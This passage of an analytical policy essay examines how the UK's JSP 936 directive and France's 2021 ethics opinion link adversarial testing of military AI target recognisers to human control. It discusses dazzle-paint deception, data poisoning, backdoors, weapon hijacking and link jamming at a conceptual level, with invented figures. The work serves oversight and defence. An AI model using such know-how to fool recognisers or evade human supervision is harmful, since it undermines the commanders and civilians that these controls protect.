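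Even on the wider reading, the duty is only to re-examine control, so a team could comply by reviewing the existing arrangement and concluding that it was adequate.

The directive also covers the people who use the system. Paragraph 129 calls it "essential" for training to include edge cases that stress the human-machine team and trigger reversionary (fallback) ways of working. "Essential" is neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear how binding this is. Paragraph 130 recommends that training needs analysis consider how users will learn to adjust their trust to different conditions. Where an AI advises an operator, paragraph 42 recommends identifying alternative sources of information. This would help against manipulation if the sources were of different kinds, since a second camera would see the same stripes but a thermal sensor might not.

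Once a system is in use, paragraphs 179 and 180 require people to monitor both the environment and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate. If the AI supports "important/risky" decisions, a subject matter expert should make additional checks on its output. These checks depend on the importance of the decision, so two recognisers that supported the same kind of strike would need the same expert check, even if paint could defeat one and the other had resisted every attack tried.

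Sari and Evans (2026) argue in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that such checks can slow targeting. They analyse an imaginary decision-support system whose recommendations rest on flawed data about civilian movements. If the system cannot meet the legal standard for verifying targets, the commander's staff must review its output themselves and may have to collect and reassess all reasonably available intelligence. That returns targeting to human speed and calls into question the reason for using the system. The ministry may have chosen "should" for expert checks because of the same concern.

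### From a bad result to a decision

Suppose a trial shows that a recogniser is 95% accurate on ordinary trucks but identifies only 20% of those in dazzle paint, the invented figures used earlier. A team that cannot remove this weakness must report it to the risk owner. Under the general rule in paragraph 6 of JSP 936, the level of confidence in the system must also be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it".

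Because the trial has reduced confidence in the recogniser, the team must either raise that confidence or have users rely on the recogniser less. To raise confidence, the team can retrain the recogniser and repeat the trial. Paragraph 172 then requires it to check the old abilities as well as the new one, since a model can lose old abilities while acquiring a new one. To reduce reliance, users can give the recogniser fewer tasks or check more of what it does. This requirement is compulsory, and is the closest the directive comes to a general link between manipulation and human control. But the risk owner decides whether the remedy is technical or human, and how large the change should be.

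Limits on use are another likely response. Paragraph 75 requires mitigations or measures that bound a system's behaviour, using constraints that may be geospatial, temporal or functional. These limits are one of the forms of human control described earlier. However, the paragraph requires them for every system from the start, so that people can quantify the risk better, and does not require anyone to tighten them after a bad trial.

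The finding may also change who has to approve the system. Under paragraph 88, each use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating, which combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The rating determines the level of approval:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
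| Moderate or Minor | The budget-holding organisation, which may delegate approval to its business-level processes |

A project with a severe rating goes to the top of the ministry even if its cost alone would not send it there. Paragraph 89 singles out AI used in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, and in novel or contentious applications. Under paragraph 90, such projects must go to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if their ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership.

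Approval is a kind of human control, so one part of this chain is binding. If the rating rises from Moderate to Major, approval must come from a higher level. The link between the trial and the rating is weak. Teams must carry out the ethical risk assessment at the outset and again when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the overall risk has changed. If a recogniser has begun to miss most of the enemy's trucks, its outputs have arguably changed materially. The wording fits less well if a trial shows that the recogniser would miss painted trucks but none has yet appeared, though paragraph 92 requires teams to manage risk throughout the system's life.

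Likelihood is also hard to estimate when an enemy is involved. If dazzle paint works, the enemy has good reason to use it, so a team that rates it unlikely because nobody has used it yet could be wrong within weeks.

Paragraph 91 contains the most severe response. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, meaning that significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, those in charge must safely halt its deployment or development until they can manage the risks. For example, the Ministry of Defence says that an operational system found to be behaving outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn from use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level.

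This is close to a binding link. If the lower bound for the recogniser were 90%, and the enemy painted four in five of its vehicles, accuracy would fall to the 35% calculated earlier and people would have to withdraw the system. But the team sets the bounds, and the example concerns a system in operation. If the recogniser were still scoring 95% in the field, a poor result on a test range would trigger a halt only if someone judged the risk unacceptable.

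Someone must also notice the fall in accuracy. The recogniser's list of detections doesn't include the trucks it misses, so the people monitoring it need an independent record of which trucks were there. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, and includes adaptation by adversaries among the causes.

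The last option is not to use AI. Paragraph 206 introduces "assurance risk", the risk that gathering evidence will itself fall short, for example because a system is too complex or adapts as it runs. If this risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt the AI. An easily manipulated system could be ruled out on this ground, but the typical causes the paragraph lists don't include an enemy.

Two other paragraphs could soften the response to a finding. Under paragraph 93, ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, provided that the senior officer for responsible AI ensures that the risks are identified and managed. Paragraph 208 allows a team to argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces. The result depends heavily on which images the comparison uses. A recogniser may beat a tired human observer on thousands of ordinary images and do far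 worse than the same observer on striped trucks. If the comparison left out the striped trucks, the argument would succeed without any evidence of how the recogniser performs when an enemy tries to deceive it.

### How human supervision can lower the rating

Under paragraph 88, the level of approval should depend on "residual risk", which the Ministry of Defence defines as the severity of a risk once safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Human supervision can be one of those safeguards. A team whose recogniser can be manipulated by an adversary can therefore add an operator to confirm each target, assume the operator will catch most errors, and give the risk a lower rating.

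This links the directive to human control indirectly but quite strongly. Suppose a recogniser that nominates targets by itself would be rated Severe because an adversary can make it mistake buses for trucks. If an operator checked every nomination, the rating might fall to Moderate. The project would then no longer need approval from the top of the ministry, which should save time, so the team has a practical reason to add the operator. But if the team could also reach Moderate by retraining the model, it would have no such reason to involve more people.

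The weakness lies in the words "working as intended". Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy's pattern causes the recogniser to nominate 50 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 nominations. If *c* is the share of these errors that the operator catches, the number that get through is

50 × (1 − *c*).

If the team assumes that the operator catches 90%, five get through. If the operator has learned to trust the recogniser and catches only 40%, 30 get through. The approval level is based on the estimate of five. The senior officials who would have seen the project at a higher rating may be the people best placed to question the assumption, but the assumption keeps the rating too low for the project to reach them.

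The directive requires teams to involve users in developing and testing the system, and paragraph 125 requires them to analyse what people contribute to its safety and resilience. These requirements suggest testing operators under attack, which the directive does not forbid. But it does not specifically require teams to measure how often operators catch errors caused by an enemy before counting operators as a safeguard. The calculation also covers only false nominations. If the pattern hides a truck from the recogniser, there is no nomination to check, so an operator who sees only nominations does not reduce the risk of missing the truck.

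There is still good reason to use residual risk, because an approver needs to judge the system as the armed forces will use it, operators included. If ratings ignored every safeguard, almost any weapon would be Critical, and the under secretary would have to approve projects that posed little danger in practice. A simpler solution would be to give the approver two ratings, one that counts the operator's checks and one that doesn't. A large gap between them would show that the risk rating depended heavily on the operator.

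### What a binding link would need

The law of armed conflict may provide part of what the directive lacks. Sari and Evans argue that if a system cannot meet the legal standards for a task, deploying it or relying on its output "without further human involvement will most likely break the law". They list adversarial action as one foreseeable cause of declining performance, and conclude that operators relying on a system to verify targets would have to monitor it for such a decline. The law could therefore oblige commanders to involve people more in attacks on targets if a result is bad enough, regardless of what JSP 936 requires.

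That obligation doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, and that the degree of certainty required varies with the circumstances. They also criticise the directive for devoting almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and only three to legal matters. One of those three requires teams to take legal advice at the start of a project and at any relevant later stage. A robustness finding ought to count as such a stage, but the ministry does not list it as one.

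JSP 936 already contains most of the parts of a binding rule. Paragraph 76 requires performance targets, known vulnerabilities go to the risk owner under paragraph 81, and paragraph 58 requires human control to be re-examined when the context changes. A rule could combine these by requiring the team to re-examine human control if a reported vulnerability takes performance below its target, and to apply a stricter arrangement that it chose in advance until a tested fix is ready. For the recogniser, an operator might have to confirm every target with a thermal sensor. The team would have to show beforehand that operators using the sensor catch the errors that paint causes.

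The directive covers everything from language models in human resources to software for command and control. In paragraph 206, the Ministry of Defence says that this breadth makes it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how to resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. That is a convincing objection to a single threshold for all systems, but a much weaker one to requiring each project to write its own threshold, and its own stricter arrangement, before the attack tests begin.

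## How JSP 936 has worked in practice

There is little public evidence of how British teams have applied JSP 936, and most of it comes from the Ministry of Defence. The ministry has appointed senior officers for responsible AI, helped to produce advice on robustness and begun to score suppliers' models. It does not appear to have published an example of a team that attacked its own system, found a weakness and changed how people control the system as a result. Such cases may be classified, since the ministry has good reason not to reveal which patterns fool its drones.

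### Part 2 and other guidance

Under JSP 936, a project's ethical risk rating determines who must approve it. The guidance on assessing that risk is in Part 2, the Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit, which was still not public in November 2025. A page called *JSP 936*, from an online ethics tool that the ministry's laboratory Dstl helped create, told outsiders to ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl for access. It said this might change, but the ministry does not appear to have published any of the toolkit since.

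The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers, describes the toolkit only briefly. The toolkit gives guidance on how ethical considerations can raise or lower familiar risks, such as those to safety, finances and reputation, or introduce new ones. Without seeing the toolkit, outsiders can't tell how teams should estimate the likelihood of a new kind of attack or the share of errors that a supervising operator will catch. The ministry could publish the method without revealing any system's rating.

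In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. Tom Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes its templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the whole system and its environment. The handbook also sets out the evidence teams should gather and the routes for escalating problems to senior officers. A finding that stripes defeat a recogniser would belong on the model card, and the system card would be a sensible place to record what the operator must do about it. The handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still being developed when Whittaker wrote.

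PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) summarises a study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. They carried out a "structured interpretive review" of the directive's requirements, so the study analyses the text rather than project histories. They grouped the difficulties into eight themes, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities before it can work well. Better methods would matter most for attack tests, because the directive doesn't specify how hard testers must try.

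### Advice from the Dstl cards

The most direct public advice on enemy attacks is in a set of online cards from the same ethics tool. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* defines robustness as the capacity to handle inputs and scenarios outside the intended design without failing catastrophically. Unlike the directive's definition, the card's definition explicitly includes adversarial attacks, so engineers who follow it have to account for dazzle paint themselves rather than leave it to security staff.

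*Measuring Robustness* advises developers to test for data manipulation, spoofing and conflicting signals, and to retest regularly as conditions change. Systems should have a response ready for adversarial interference, such as switching to a predefined safe mode or passing the problem to human operators. This links enemy attack to human control more explicitly than anything in the directive does.

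Like the directive's fail-safe option, this response depends on detecting the attack. The advice is also about attacks during use, so it doesn't cover a trial that shows in advance that the recogniser will miss most striped trucks. The team could foresee that the system won't escalate these cases and give the operator more to do from the start, but the card doesn't recommend this.

Escalation can also overload the people it relies on. In an invented example, one operator supervises 20 drones, and an enemy's decoys cause each drone to send three requests for help in ten minutes. The operator receives 60 requests, or one every ten seconds. An enemy who knew about the fallback could trigger it deliberately.

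*Measuring Security* covers manipulated inputs and data poisoning. It advises that how much security a system needs depends on its use, the consequences of failure and the adversarial environment, and that protection should not interfere with the system's function. This advice is reasonable, but it does not specify what level of security a system must reach to pass.

All the cards are discussion aids for project teams. Their disclaimer states that using them does not remove the need for an ethical risk assessment or the other processes in JSP 936, so a team could ignore the advice on escalation without breaking a rule. The cards may still influence what teams test. Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl, describes workshops on ethics and harm prompted by the ministry's principles of reliability and human-centricity. Participants considered misuse, abuse and the use of a system outside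 its original context, and the workshop results typically informed the testing strategy. A binding link would also require the test results to shape the operator's role.

### The senior officers' report

The senior officers' report covers 17 organisations, each of which has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit annual statements on how their organisations follow the Ministry of Defence's AI policies, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The ministry published a summary of the findings in October 2025, but the summary gives almost no detail about individual organisations.

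Most organisations reported that AI was part of their strategy to some extent, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had built the directive into their existing assurance processes. A few had dedicated AI centres, and a minority were not yet using AI. The only two organisations quoted by name are the Army, which wanted to avoid "overly bureaucratic" governance, and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces and warned against understating how hard it is to acquire and assure AI responsibly.

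These totals are weak evidence about weapons, because only four of the 17 organisations supply fighting forces: the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. The others include the UK Hydrographic Office, the Oil and Pipeline Agency and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. A finding about "most" organisations could be true without applying to any of the four.

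The report doesn't mention adversarial testing, spoofing or data poisoning. It covers security only in passing, for example by listing cyber specialists among the people a good AI team needs. This doesn't show that nobody runs attack tests, because the senior officers are not testers or certifiers and the ministry would be unwise to publish a list of weaknesses. But the ministry could have reported how many organisations run such tests, and how many have changed an operator's role as a result, without identifying any system.

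According to the report, all the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in their statements. The report also says that the ministry manages risks at the lowest appropriate level and that project leaders escalate only the more significant ones. A local team without a specialist in attacking AI may run a weak test, find little and have nothing to escalate.

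Findings can also get lost between organisations. The officers expect research and procurement teams to hand over more AI systems to the organisations that will use them, and some are formalising coordination groups to keep oversight continuous. If a laboratory discovers that a pattern works only below 30 metres, the unit that flies the drone needs to know. The ministry recommends appointing working-level Responsible AI Officers, who could report incidents and pass on guidance. They could also pass back information from operators, for instance when one notices that the enemy has repainted its trucks.

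The report's account of context-appropriate human involvement emphasises accountability more than catching errors. The Ministry of Defence focuses on the human as "the accountable actor" and ties the need for intervention to each person's legal obligations, from development through to use. This makes it clearer who answers for a decision, but an operator can be fully accountable for a strike and still have no way of noticing that an enemy has deceived the recogniser. On this account, a robustness finding should affect human control when it shows that people can no longer meet their legal duties. Sari and Evans make a similar argument about the law of armed conflict.

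### Early experience in the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of a meeting on 24 May 2024, records how two organisations began to apply JSP 936, which the ministry had issued internally but not yet published. The Army was setting up an AI centre to support the senior officer responsible for AI ethics, build a full picture of its AI projects and prepare compliance statements. This work was mostly administrative, but an organisation has to know which AI systems it owns before it can test them.

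The Submarine Delivery Agency, which manages submarine procurement and support for the Royal Navy, had well-established safety processes and wanted to fit AI into them. It described "risk balance cases and risk tolerances" as critical to its oversight. A risk tolerance is an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and could in principle serve as the pass mark that JSP 936 lacks. If an attack test showed that a system exceeded the tolerance, the agency would have to respond, though it might do so by changing the equipment.

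The agency's presentation repeated the UK's commitment to maintain human control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however the UK uses AI in its strategic systems. The rule applies regardless of test results, so no one has to choose a threshold, but the UK gives up any speed that automation might offer. Few people would want such a fixed rule for software that sorts drone footage.

The panel connected robustness and human control more closely than the directive does. One suggestion was that suppliers should build in "a dial for human involvement" so that users could set suitable limits. This would make a binding link between the two much easier to apply. If a trial went badly, a commander could move the recogniser to a setting in which an operator watches all the footage, without waiting for the supplier to redesign it. With only an on/off switch, the commander would have to accept the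 weakness or stop using the system.

The panel also discussed urgent capability requirements, the process by which the ministry buys equipment quickly for current operations. One participant pointed out that short testing times make it harder to measure how predictable a system is, and suggested that more explainable AI might have to compensate. The minutes also record the view that trading robustness and reliability for speed would be "questionable", which makes human-centricity and good human-machine teaming a key consideration.

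This comes close to saying that people should do more when the evidence of robustness is weaker. The minutes don't record who made the point or any decision to turn it into a rule. The idea also has a practical difficulty, because a rushed purchase leaves less time both to test the software and to train operators.

### Robustness scores in procurement

The AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models, is the clearest sign that the ministry intends to produce robustness findings. In November 2025, the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced that the platform would assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements such as those in JSP 936. The centre developed it with Advai, a British AI company, and built on earlier Royal Navy work in which the ministry first ran independent side-by-side tests of models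 from several suppliers. The centre aimed to have the platform running by March 2026.

The announcement doesn't specify the attacks or how the results combine into a score. A good average across many kinds of disturbance could hide one easily made pattern that fools the model nearly every time. The platform also scores only models, so the results can't show how many induced errors an operator would catch. But they arrive before the fuller pre-deployment testing, so a project team can still design the operator's job around a known weakness.

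A current Ministry of Defence competition will show how much robustness counts. In September 2026, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invited suppliers to enter object-detection models for autonomous drones that will fly over land as part of an AI-enabled swarm. The first stage runs from 16 September to 11 October. In the second, which ends on 30 October, suppliers will work more closely with military users and use increasingly representative data.

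The notice asks for "strong model performance" and mentions neither deception by an enemy nor human control. The ministry planned to explain its evaluation approach to suppliers at a separate session, so the competition may include attack tests. The choice of test images could decide the winner. Suppose model A identifies 95% of ordinary vehicles and 20% of vehicles with an enemy pattern, while model B identifies 90% and 70%. If *m* is the share of vehicles with the pattern, their overall accuracies are

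A: 95% − 75% × *m*

B: 90% − 20% × *m*

The two are equal when *m* is 5/55, or about 9%. Model A would win a competition on clean images, but model B would be better in any battle where the enemy marked more than one vehicle in 11.

The ministry intends to add "multiple layers of decision-making behaviour" to the swarm later. This may leave people with less to do after the ministry has chosen the vision model, so a weakness that an operator could previously have corrected would matter more. Someone would need to review the robustness results again then, even if the model had not changed.

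Contracts also affect whether findings stay current. CSIS found that the directive's duties to monitor performance and to renew assurance after a model is modified do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. The senior officers likewise said more consistent terms were urgently needed. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that 26 companies won four-year contracts for decision-support software under Asgard, a targeting programme that the ministry says has more than £1 billion of funding. If such a contract doesn't oblige the supplier to retest when the enemy adopts a new deception, the ministry has to pay for the test separately or run it itself.

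Military aviation has been more cautious. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft systems rely on models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined operational design domain. A fixed model is easier to assure because its test results still apply once it is in service. It is also slower to adapt to new camouflage, so changes in human control may be the quickest remedy while a replacement is being certified. The authority adds that designers can make the AI component less critical, which would limit the harm from a successful attack.

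### Policy changes in 2026

On 10 June 2026, the defence secretary and the ministry's senior leaders wrote to all staff about adopting AI faster. In their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which is sponsoring the swarm competition. They also promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI and committed to developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework for using AI. The letter did not change the duties in JSP 936.

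Two of the letter's promises could produce better findings. The ministry will work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. It will also include AI in all major exercises and record the lessons in a structured way. Exercises are particularly good for testing human control, because the opposing side can paint its trucks, and observers can count how many the recogniser misses and how many of its errors the operators catch.

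In the letter, the leaders also called for a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI". They were writing about everyday work across the department, where reluctance to use a helpful tool is a real drawback. But an operator needs to keep some of that scepticism when an enemy is trying to deceive a recognition system, and the leaders didn't distinguish between the two situations.

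The UK has changed prime minister since then, and the new government has continued to expand military AI. War on the Rocks reports that the government announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States on 22 September, and that the Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The article calls for guardrails, including mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces deploy AI. The coming review of JSP 936 could add a duty to test operators, as well as systems, under foreseeable attack.

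## France's 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons

France began by asking how much autonomy a lethal weapon may have, a narrower question than the UK's. In April 2021 its armed forces ministry published the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021). The committee rejected fully autonomous weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. It recognised that an enemy might hijack or deceive such a weapon, or poison its training data, but proposed few specific safeguards against these dangers. Under the opinion, no test result automatically leads to more human control. The clearest link between testing and control runs the other way, since the committee wants more testing where people supervise less.

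### The committee and its opinion

A ministerial order of July 2019 created the committee, and the minister formally set it up on 10 January 2020. The minister chose its 18 members. Bernard Pêcheur, its president, came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. His deputy, General Henri Bentégeat, was a former chief of the defence staff. The others included serving officers, academics, a neurologist, the head of a banking group and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre.

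The committee advises political and military leaders on ethical questions raised by new technology and changes in military work. It reports directly to the defence minister, as one of its members wrote in War on the Rocks. Its guidelines are not binding, even where it writes that a commander "should never" do something. A French weapons team has to follow them only if someone with authority has made them an instruction, whereas JSP 936 already applies to British ministry staff.

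The minister requested this opinion on the day she set up the committee. The French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), and the English translation are both dated 29 April 2021, and the committee used the same date when it cited the opinion in 2022. References sometimes give 6 January 2021, a date that does not appear in the published text. It may belong to an earlier version, since one annex still calls the document an interim report.

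The opinion does not cover remotely piloted aircraft, simple automatic devices such as a mine that detects a ship, or software that only helps people decide. It therefore excludes a recogniser that marks vehicles in drone footage for an operator. It would cover that recogniser as part of an armed drone that searched a stretch of road and attacked the military trucks it identified, so that drone is the example used here.

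### SALA and SALIA

The committee defined two categories in paragraph 52. One is the SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*, or LAWS in the English version), which can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond the framework its commanders have set. It can also compute a decision to act when no commander has assessed the situation.

A SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, or PALWS) carries out tasks that a commander assigns after assessing the situation. These may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space and under set conditions. A SALIA must have safeguards that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep the command from abandoning its duties to assess the situation and report.

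If a commander orders the armed drone to attack military trucks on one road for two hours, the drone is a SALIA as long as it has the safeguards, even if nobody approves each strike. It would be a SALA if it could move on to the next road, or start targeting buses, without human approval.

The committee defines a SALA narrowly. In a July 2020 report published by the Assemblée nationale, French members of parliament used the term more broadly, for weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The two-hour drone would already be a SALA by that definition. The committee's definition is closer to the armed forces' idea of a "fully autonomous" system, which is not subordinate to the chain of command and does not yet exist. According to a heading in the parliamentary report, such a weapon is of no operational interest to the forces. France therefore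 gave up little by renouncing SALA, and most of the practical protection has to come from the conditions on SALIA.

Deceiving a SALIA does not turn it into a SALA. Suppose an enemy's pattern makes a school bus look like an army truck to a SALIA drone, and the drone attacks the bus. The drone has applied the rules it was given without changing them, inside the right area and at the right time, but it has misidentified the target.

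The definition's safeguards may cover hijacking by an enemy, depending on whether one reads the English or the French text. The English text requires safeguards against "failures" and "misuse", and the French terms are *failles* and *détournements*. *Détournement* can mean either misuse or hijacking. The committee used it in paragraphs 70 and 94 for an attacker taking over a weapon through its computers, but wrote *utilisation inappropriée* for ordinary misuse in paragraph 111. If *détournements* means hijacking in the definition too, a SALIA must by definition have safeguards against an enemy hijacking it.

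A test showing that an enemy could take over the drone would then disqualify it as a SALIA until someone repaired it. This would be severe, although it would not require more human control. But the committee did not draw this conclusion, and a literal reading of principle P5 would exclude almost every system, because the French text calls for guarantees against *any* flaw and *any* hijacking. Vassilev and colleagues found that building models that resist evasion and stay accurate is still an open problem, so no designer can give such guarantees for a weapon that uses machine learning. The committee presumably meant to require less than perfect prevention, but it didn't specify how much less.

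### Why the committee rejects SALA

The French government had already renounced SALA in 2019, when the minister promised that "Terminator" would not parade on Bastille Day. The committee endorsed the decision for four main reasons, in paragraphs 13 and 60 to 62:

- A SALA would break the chain of command.
- It would conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces.
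- It would offer no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law.
- It would be contrary to military ethics, including honour, dignity and the controlled use of force.

The committee also feared that SALA would spread to other states and groups and damage cohesion among soldiers, and that the public would reject them. It wanted France to refuse to use, make or export them.

The committee did not include vulnerability to an enemy among these reasons. It discussed hacking and deception later, in a chapter on the risks of SALIA. Those passages could still support two of the reasons, because an enemy who can alter a sensor's input makes compliance with the law harder to assure, and a hijacked weapon is no longer at the state's disposal. The committee made neither argument. Its example of a legal difficulty is a soldier who faces an armed person with an adult's build and a child's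 features. That case is hard to program because judgement depends on context, even when no one is trying to deceive the machine.

The case against SALA does not depend on manipulation either. A SALA that no enemy could fool could still act outside its commander's framework, so the objections about command, the constitution and ethics would stand. The refusal therefore applies however well a SALA performs in tests, like the UK's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. But the refusal does not address the risk that an enemy could fool a SALIA.

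### What an enemy could do to a SALIA

The passages on hacking, deception, corrupted data, lost communications and learning during use are scattered through the opinion and its annexes.

| Paragraph | Danger | Safeguard attached |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | Vulnerability to cyber attack, as one of several operating risks | The general conditions on all SALIA |
| 86 | Machine learning that gives results people find hard to explain | Characterise the data used for training and qualification |
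| 87–88, 118–119 | Unwanted behaviour after learning during a mission | Preferably train later, offline; specify when learning during a mission is allowed |
| 93–94 | An attacker takes control of a weapon or changes its targeting | None in the passage |
| 95 | Poisoned training data, backdoors and deception | None in the passage; paragraph 140 returns to these weaknesses |
| 132–133 | Loss of the link, or another need for people to take control | Several options, including self-destruction and a way to abort |
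| Annex 3 | Loss of the link during a mission | Keep to the last orders received |
| Annex 5 | Loss of the link, a sensor or a positioning signal | Questions for the project team to answer |

Paragraph 94 connects enemy action to human control most directly. The committee warned that a lack of "ultimate human control" over opening fire could make it easier for an attacker to divert a weapon. This reasoning is sound for hijacking. If a hacker redirects a drone to a village, a person who has to approve the strike may notice that nobody ordered it. Approval helps less against deception, because the target looks like one the commander ordered. The committee attached no guideline to the warning, so the warning is an argument for human control, not a requirement.

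In paragraph 95, the committee named poisoned training data, backdoors and *leurrage* (deception, from the French word for a decoy). This list is more complete than that in the UK's 2022 strategy, which left out evasion. But the committee introduced all three as methods of computer attack, so the opinion, like the UK's reliability principle, might not cover physical deception such as painted trucks.

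The only follow-up comes in paragraph 140, where the two versions again differ. The English says the weaknesses "should also be taken into account" along with methods for reducing the risk of computer attack. The French is stricter, calling for teams to set out the weaknesses and the methods in detail. Neither version calls for attacking the system and measuring the result. The Defence Ethics Committee does not use "robust" as a property of AI in the 2021 opinion. It defined robustness only later, in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (2025).

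The advice on learning during a mission gives better protection against poisoning. In paragraph 119, the committee preferred to keep further training offline, so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system. This would prevent an enemy from corrupting the drone's training during a flight. However, guideline G9 still allows learning during a mission, asking only that someone specify the conditions for it. Offline training also does not deal with the staged decoys described earlier.

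### When the enemy cuts the link

People can stop a weapon in flight only if their orders reach it. In paragraph 133, the committee listed ways to help them take control: constant communication, tracking the weapon's position, a device that aborts the manoeuvre, self-destruction if the link fails, and orders confirmed by two different means. Confirming orders by two means is a good defence against forged orders, because an attacker would have to imitate both channels. Constant communication is less clearly an advantage, because an enemy can attack the link.

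The committee suggested self-destruction as one option for a weapon that loses its link, but Annex 3 reproduces a definition from the armed forces' joint doctrine centre that would allow the weapon to carry on. Under that definition, a "semi-autonomous" weapon that loses its link must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received. The framework may include instructions to return, or to wait for the link after completing the mission. Commanders may also cut the link on purpose, for example to avoid detection.

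The choice has a large effect when an enemy combines jamming with deception. Suppose that the armed drone makes 50 wrong choices of target in every 1,000, as in the earlier invented example, and that an operator who can call off an attack only by radio catches 90% of the errors they see. If the enemy jams the link in 60% of cases and the drone carries on regardless, the number of wrong strikes is

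50 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 32.

If the drone turns back whenever it loses the link, only 20 of the 50 errors reach the operator, who misses two. But the enemy has then prevented 60% of all attacks, including the correct ones. A commander might accept that loss over a town but not when defending a position from attack. In Annex 5, the committee told project teams to work out for themselves how a system should behave without communications, and whether it needs a "degraded mode" for the loss of a sensor or a positioning signal.

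### The conditions on command

The committee grouped its conditions for SALIA under five headings: command, risk control, legal compliance, competence and confidence. Most of the conditions apply to every SALIA, whether or not tests have found a weakness.

Under guideline G6, the command must define each mission's target, constraints, rules of engagement and limits in time and space. A SALIA should never operate without this framework, or be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes. Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission (G5), and it must explicitly approve any new framework, even in an emergency (G7). One SALIA may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval (G8).

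These limits reduce the harm an enemy can cause, though they were not designed for that purpose. A drone restricted to one road for two hours can attack only the buses on that road during that time. But the limits help only if the weapon stays within them. A hijacker who can rewrite the mission can also rewrite its limits, and a false positioning signal could make the drone search the wrong road without its software detecting a breach.

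Under paragraph 116, the command sets the degree of control "for each piece of equipment and each context". This is similar to the UK's context-appropriate human involvement and has the same weakness, in that a commander may tighten control after a bad finding but does not have to.

The committee warned in paragraph 101 that automation can weaken people's ability to detect errors, encourage blind trust and leave them unwilling to take over. It also wrote that people must not be treated as a last resort for any situation, including those the automation cannot handle. The press digest SDQuébec (2021) nevertheless said that SALIA differ from SALA because people can retake control as a last resort. The committee's warning also applies to the advice in the British Dstl cards to pass some problems to an operator when an enemy interferes. An operator who has spent hours trusting a machine that was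 right may not respond in time to a sudden request for help.

Under Guideline G4, teams should assess the risk that human control will deteriorate, from research through to use. Paragraph 131 and the training guidelines call for soldiers to understand a system's limits and question its suggestions. A robustness finding would be useful in that training, since an operator who has seen the recogniser fail on striped trucks has a concrete reason to doubt it. The committee didn't ask anyone to measure whether this training helps operators catch more errors.

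### Testing and human supervision

Guidelines G13 and G18 call for technical and operational validation before a SALIA enters service and throughout its life, with a clear qualification process for critical functions. They set no pass mark and don't mention tests against an enemy.

Paragraph 140 describes an approach that considers a function's potential impact together with how closely people supervise it. Under this approach, AI functions with high impact and little supervision need particularly thorough qualification. In the armed drone, the function that picks targets would need much deeper testing than the one that holds altitude, and deeper still if nobody watched the flight.

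The level of human supervision thus determines how much testing a system needs. Under a binding link, the test results would determine the level of supervision. A rule based on the French approach could come close to this. If low supervision is acceptable only after thorough qualification, then a function that fails qualification must have either more supervision or less impact. The drone's operators might have to approve each target, or the drone might be limited to attacking fixed radar sites that commanders had already identified, rather than vehicles. The committee didn't propose such a rule, and under its approach a system could be tested thoroughly and still fail. It presented the approach as one proposal, after noting that the ministry had been studying the risks of AI since 2019.

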